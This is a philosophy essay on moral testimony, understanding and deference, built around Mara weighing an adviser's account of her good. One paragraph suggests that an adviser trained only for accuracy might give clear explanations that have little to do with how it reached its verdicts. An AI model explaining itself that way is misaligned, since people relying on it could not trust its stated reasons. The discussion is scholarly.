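Alison Hills set out an influential account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, restates it. Someone understands why a claim is true if she accepts the claim, correctly identifies the reason for it, and has six abilities. Take the claim that Mara should choose the school with the late start, and the reason that she lies awake before early mornings. She understands why if she can:

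- follow the adviser's explanation
- explain it in her own words
- work out which school to choose when she hears about the sleep
- give the sleep as the reason when she hears which school to choose
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as turning down a free lift that leaves at half past five
- give the right reason in a similar case, such as advice to avoid breakfast meetings.

The last two abilities distinguish understanding why from knowing why. If Mara has only memorised the adviser's sentence, she knows why the late start is better but may still accept the lift. So even a summary that preserves the reasons cannot guarantee that she understands her good, because she may be unable to use them.

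Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim, which takes practice and is seldom learned from a description. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge.

Sliwa thinks the list is too narrow. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much for acquiring it. Mara's case makes the objection plausible. Before teaching a single lesson, she might read enough teachers' memoirs to explain why teachers love the work and predict which of them will stay in it, but few people would say that she already understood what was good about teaching.

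### Understanding and compression

Someone who understands a subject can deal with new cases. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), this is because she has a mental model of how the subject's parts depend on one another, which lets her predict what she has not yet seen. The model also leaves her with less to remember, as when Kepler compressed two decades of planetary observations into three laws.

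In the standard notation, a model *M* compresses some data *D* if

L(*M*) + L(*D* | *M*) < L(*D*),

where L is length in bits. The first term is the cost of stating the model, and the second is the cost of recording whatever the model fails to predict. Suppose Mara has the adviser's verdicts on fifty pairs of flats. Recording the winner of each pair takes 50 bits. She notices that the quieter flat won 47 times. If that rule takes 12 bits to state and the three exceptions take about 20, her record shrinks to 32 bits, and she can make a good guess about the next pair.

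Some computer scientists conclude that understanding is compression. Queloz and Beckmann disagree, because people can compress the same data by grasping different structures. A stenographer could shorten the planetary records by rewriting them in shorthand, but she would be using patterns in the notation and would learn nothing about the planets.

Mara could make the stenographer's kind of progress. Perhaps the adviser always describes the better flat first. "Take the first one" would then shorten her record even more than the rule about quiet, but she would have learned about the adviser's writing habits rather than her own good. She would discover this only when she had to choose between two flats the adviser had not described.

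The same paper suggests why people look for understanding in those they rely on. A mechanic's results take years to collect, so it is quicker to test his understanding by spending a minute asking what would happen if the thermostat stuck. A doctor explaining a diagnosis only has to show enough understanding to earn the patient's trust, whereas a teacher tries to pass on the whole model. Mara's page might earn trust as a doctor's explanation does, without passing on the whole model.

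Her usual way of judging experts may also work less well on the adviser. Queloz and Beckmann say that good explanations indicate understanding because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to keep producing them without it. They also expect systems trained only for accuracy to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. Such an adviser might give Mara a clear explanation that had little to do with how it reached its verdict.

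### Simplifications that are not true

A model short enough to teach is seldom strictly true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that some falsehoods help people understand a subject, and calls them felicitous falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another. No gas is like that, but the law shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another, and it is accurate enough unless the gas is very dense or very cold.

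Mara's page might include the line "An evening in company is worth the same to you whoever you spend it with." This is false, since she would rather see her mother than her old boss, but it still helps her see what is wrong with a cheap flat an hour away from everyone she knows. Hills requires the reason to be true, so she could not count this as understanding in the strict sense. Hills could accept a more careful line, such as "When you choose a flat, how often you have company matters more than whose company it is."

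The difference is small if Mara knows where the simplification stops working. Queloz and Beckmann count patterned errors as a sign of understanding, because a person with a good model makes mistakes where the model's assumptions fail, whereas someone without one makes them erratically. If the page includes a warning that it leaves out differences between people, she will not use it to decide whose birthday to miss. A lossy summary can therefore give her some real understanding of a limited range of cases, but she needs to know which cases those are.

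### Whether it is wrong to take someone's word

Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems stranger to take her word on whether it is wrong to eat them. Hills's explanation is that the hearer doesn't gain an understanding of the reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so in Hills's view his action lacks moral worth. She thinks a virtuous person responds to those reasons herself and is "her own moral compass", a phrase that *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes from Hills's 2009 paper.

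Hills accepts that people whose moral judgment is poor may do better to find somebody who can tell them what to do. Similarly, a temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to copy him. Even if understanding is better than second-hand knowledge, it does not follow that ignoring reliable testimony would help. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes this point, arguing that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. Mara would not understand teaching any better if she refused to listen to the adviser.

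Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that moral testimony poses no special problem. She points to ordinary requests for advice, such as a couple asking a friend whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. The friend has no money at stake and may also be better at judging what is fair. Hills would want the couple to treat the friend's answer as material for their own reflection. Sliwa replies that if they suspect themselves of bias, more reflection may be what they should avoid, because the bias could distort that too. If Mara is afraid of telling her clients that she is leaving, she has the same reason not to reopen the question every evening.

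Sliwa argues that the troubling cases seem strange because of something other than testimony. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he needs to ask. The question about meat seems strange because thoughtful people disagree about it, and someone who asks one friend could have got the opposite answer from another. She compares it to a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake, where the owner cannot settle the matter by believing one of them. Hills accepts that these factors explain some of the strangeness, but says it is still disputed whether they explain all of it.

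Sliwa's point about controversy limits how far her defence can support Mara's adviser. Whether Mara sleeps badly before early mornings is not controversial in this way, but philosophers of well-being have disagreed for centuries about whether friendship is good for a person in itself or only because she enjoys it. By Sliwa's standard, Mara should not settle the question about friendship by taking one expert's word unless she has some way to tell that this expert is right, and the credentials problem makes that hard.

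In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise the risk that they will do wrong. If a friend is better than Mara at judging questions about lying, Mara is more likely to wrong somebody by insisting on her own judgment. Enoch concludes that deferring is sometimes admirable and even required, though he agrees that there is something fishy about it.

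### When the subject is one's own good

Both sides' main arguments lose some force when applied to Mara's own good. Enoch relies on a duty not to do wrong, but if Mara misjudges what is good for her, she bears most of the loss herself, and it is doubtful that she has a duty to minimize it. She still has a prudential reason to listen to someone who knows better. Hills's argument is weaker here because nobody expects a person to earn moral credit by looking after herself.

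This kind of deference can be harmless in medicine. Hills discusses Julia Markovits's argument that a patient who takes a medicine because the doctor recommends it can be doing the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that the doctor responds to evidence about the medicine, whereas the patient responds only to the doctor. She is right that they differ, but the difference doesn't harm the patient, since the medicine works regardless of what he understands about it.

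Parts of Mara's good are like the medicine. If the town is quieter, she will sleep better there even if she doesn't know why sleep matters. But if she phones her mother every Sunday only because the adviser recommends it, she may get few of the benefits of being close to her mother. Teaching is somewhere in between. She gets the pay and holidays whatever her reasons for teaching, but if she does not see what is good about helping a child to read, she cannot tell which parts of the job deserve her effort, and she may keep a perfect attendance register while rushing the slowest reader.

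Trust also makes it harder for Mara to adapt the aim. Suppose each year brings a one in ten chance of a change that would reverse the advice to teach. By the end of the seventh year, at least one such change is more likely than not to have happened. Mara can consult the adviser again, but she has to know when to ask. Sliwa describes a woman, Anna, who cannot always tell whether her emails are rude, so she shows the doubtful ones to a friend. This works because Anna already has the concept of rudeness and can usually tell when she is unsure. If the advice depends on a kind of tiredness that Mara cannot recognise, the tiredness may set in without her noticing anything to ask about.

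The philosopher Robert Howell, whose view Hills summarises, raises a worry about character. He accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony. But he argues that virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together, and a belief she has taken from someone else may be disconnected from her feelings and motives. She may know that she should help the needy and feel no wish to do it. Mara could likewise believe, sincerely and correctly, that teaching is best for her, but the belief would not feel like her own if she dreaded every Monday and felt a pang when she read advertisements for translators.

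Hills answers that a belief based on testimony need not stay isolated. People are sometimes moved by what others tell them, and sometimes do not care about what they have worked out for themselves. Trust may also come first and the feelings later. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Mara must not begin on trust, and Callard's music student began in much the same way. But the reply does not help if the feelings never follow. After ten years of Mondays like that, most people would doubt that the account had been right about her.

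Or Mara might stop making her own decisions. In another of Sliwa's examples, a timid woman named Maria decides that she can never do anything right and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa finds this very troubling, and thinks it would be just as bad if Maria deferred to him about clothes and food. But Sliwa denies that this is a case of testimony, because people who rely on testimony use it to form beliefs so that they can decide for themselves.

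Even if the adviser were nearly always right about Mara's good, she would still have decisions to make. She may fully believe the account and stay in the city anyway because a friend there is ill and needs her. But if she has only the verdict, she cannot judge how much she would be giving up by staying.

### Between full understanding and blind trust

Mara's understanding can come in degrees. Suppose she has taught for two years when the head offers her an office job at the same school. It pays 400 euros a month more and involves no classes. The adviser had written "Teach in the town" on its page and given as the main reason that she needs to see the effect of her work on particular people.

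| What Mara has | What she can do about the offer |
|---|---|
| Only the verdict | See that it was about teaching, and guess |
| The verdict and good reasons to trust the adviser | Ask the adviser again and rely on its answer, or guess if she can no longer ask |
| The main reason as well, on the adviser's word | See that the office job probably lacks what made teaching good for her |
| The ability to use that reason herself | Ask for two mornings of reading lessons a week, or see that running the school library would suit her too |

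Neither Hills nor Sliwa asks which of these people has endorsed the account, but their arguments suggest different answers. For Hills, the important difference is between the last two rows, because Mara responds to the reason itself only in the last. For Sliwa, it is between the first two. Once Mara has good grounds for thinking the adviser is right about this question, she may believe its answer as reasonably as she believes her doctor. It is less clear whether her belief also counts as considered approval of the account, because in the second row, as with implicit faith, she has judged only the adviser. In the third row, she at least has something to object to. She might reply that she has never cared much about seeing the effect of her work, and the adviser would have to answer her.

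Testimony can help Mara gain understanding. Sliwa notes that people often give a reason along with a verdict, for example that a remark was wrong because it was cruel. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes testimony that asks for deference from testimony in which speaker and hearer cooperate, and argues that the second kind can give the hearer moral understanding. If Mara asks why the office job would be worse, tries out her own answer about the library and lets the adviser correct her, she practises the abilities Hills lists.

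Mara can be in different rows for different lines of the account. She can use the considerations about rent herself, accept the ones about sleep because the adviser has been right about her sleep before, and have only the verdict on the two kinds of tiredness. It matters which lines she takes on trust. She would lose little by leaving train fares to the adviser, since a mistake about them would only cost her some money. But if she does not understand what the move is for, she will find it harder to teach well, to recognise when she should stop, or to care about the work as her own. With only one page to fill, the adviser should spend most of it on what would make teaching good for her. The ten considerations she could follow from the start were mostly ones she would have lost little by leaving to the adviser, like the rent and the pay.
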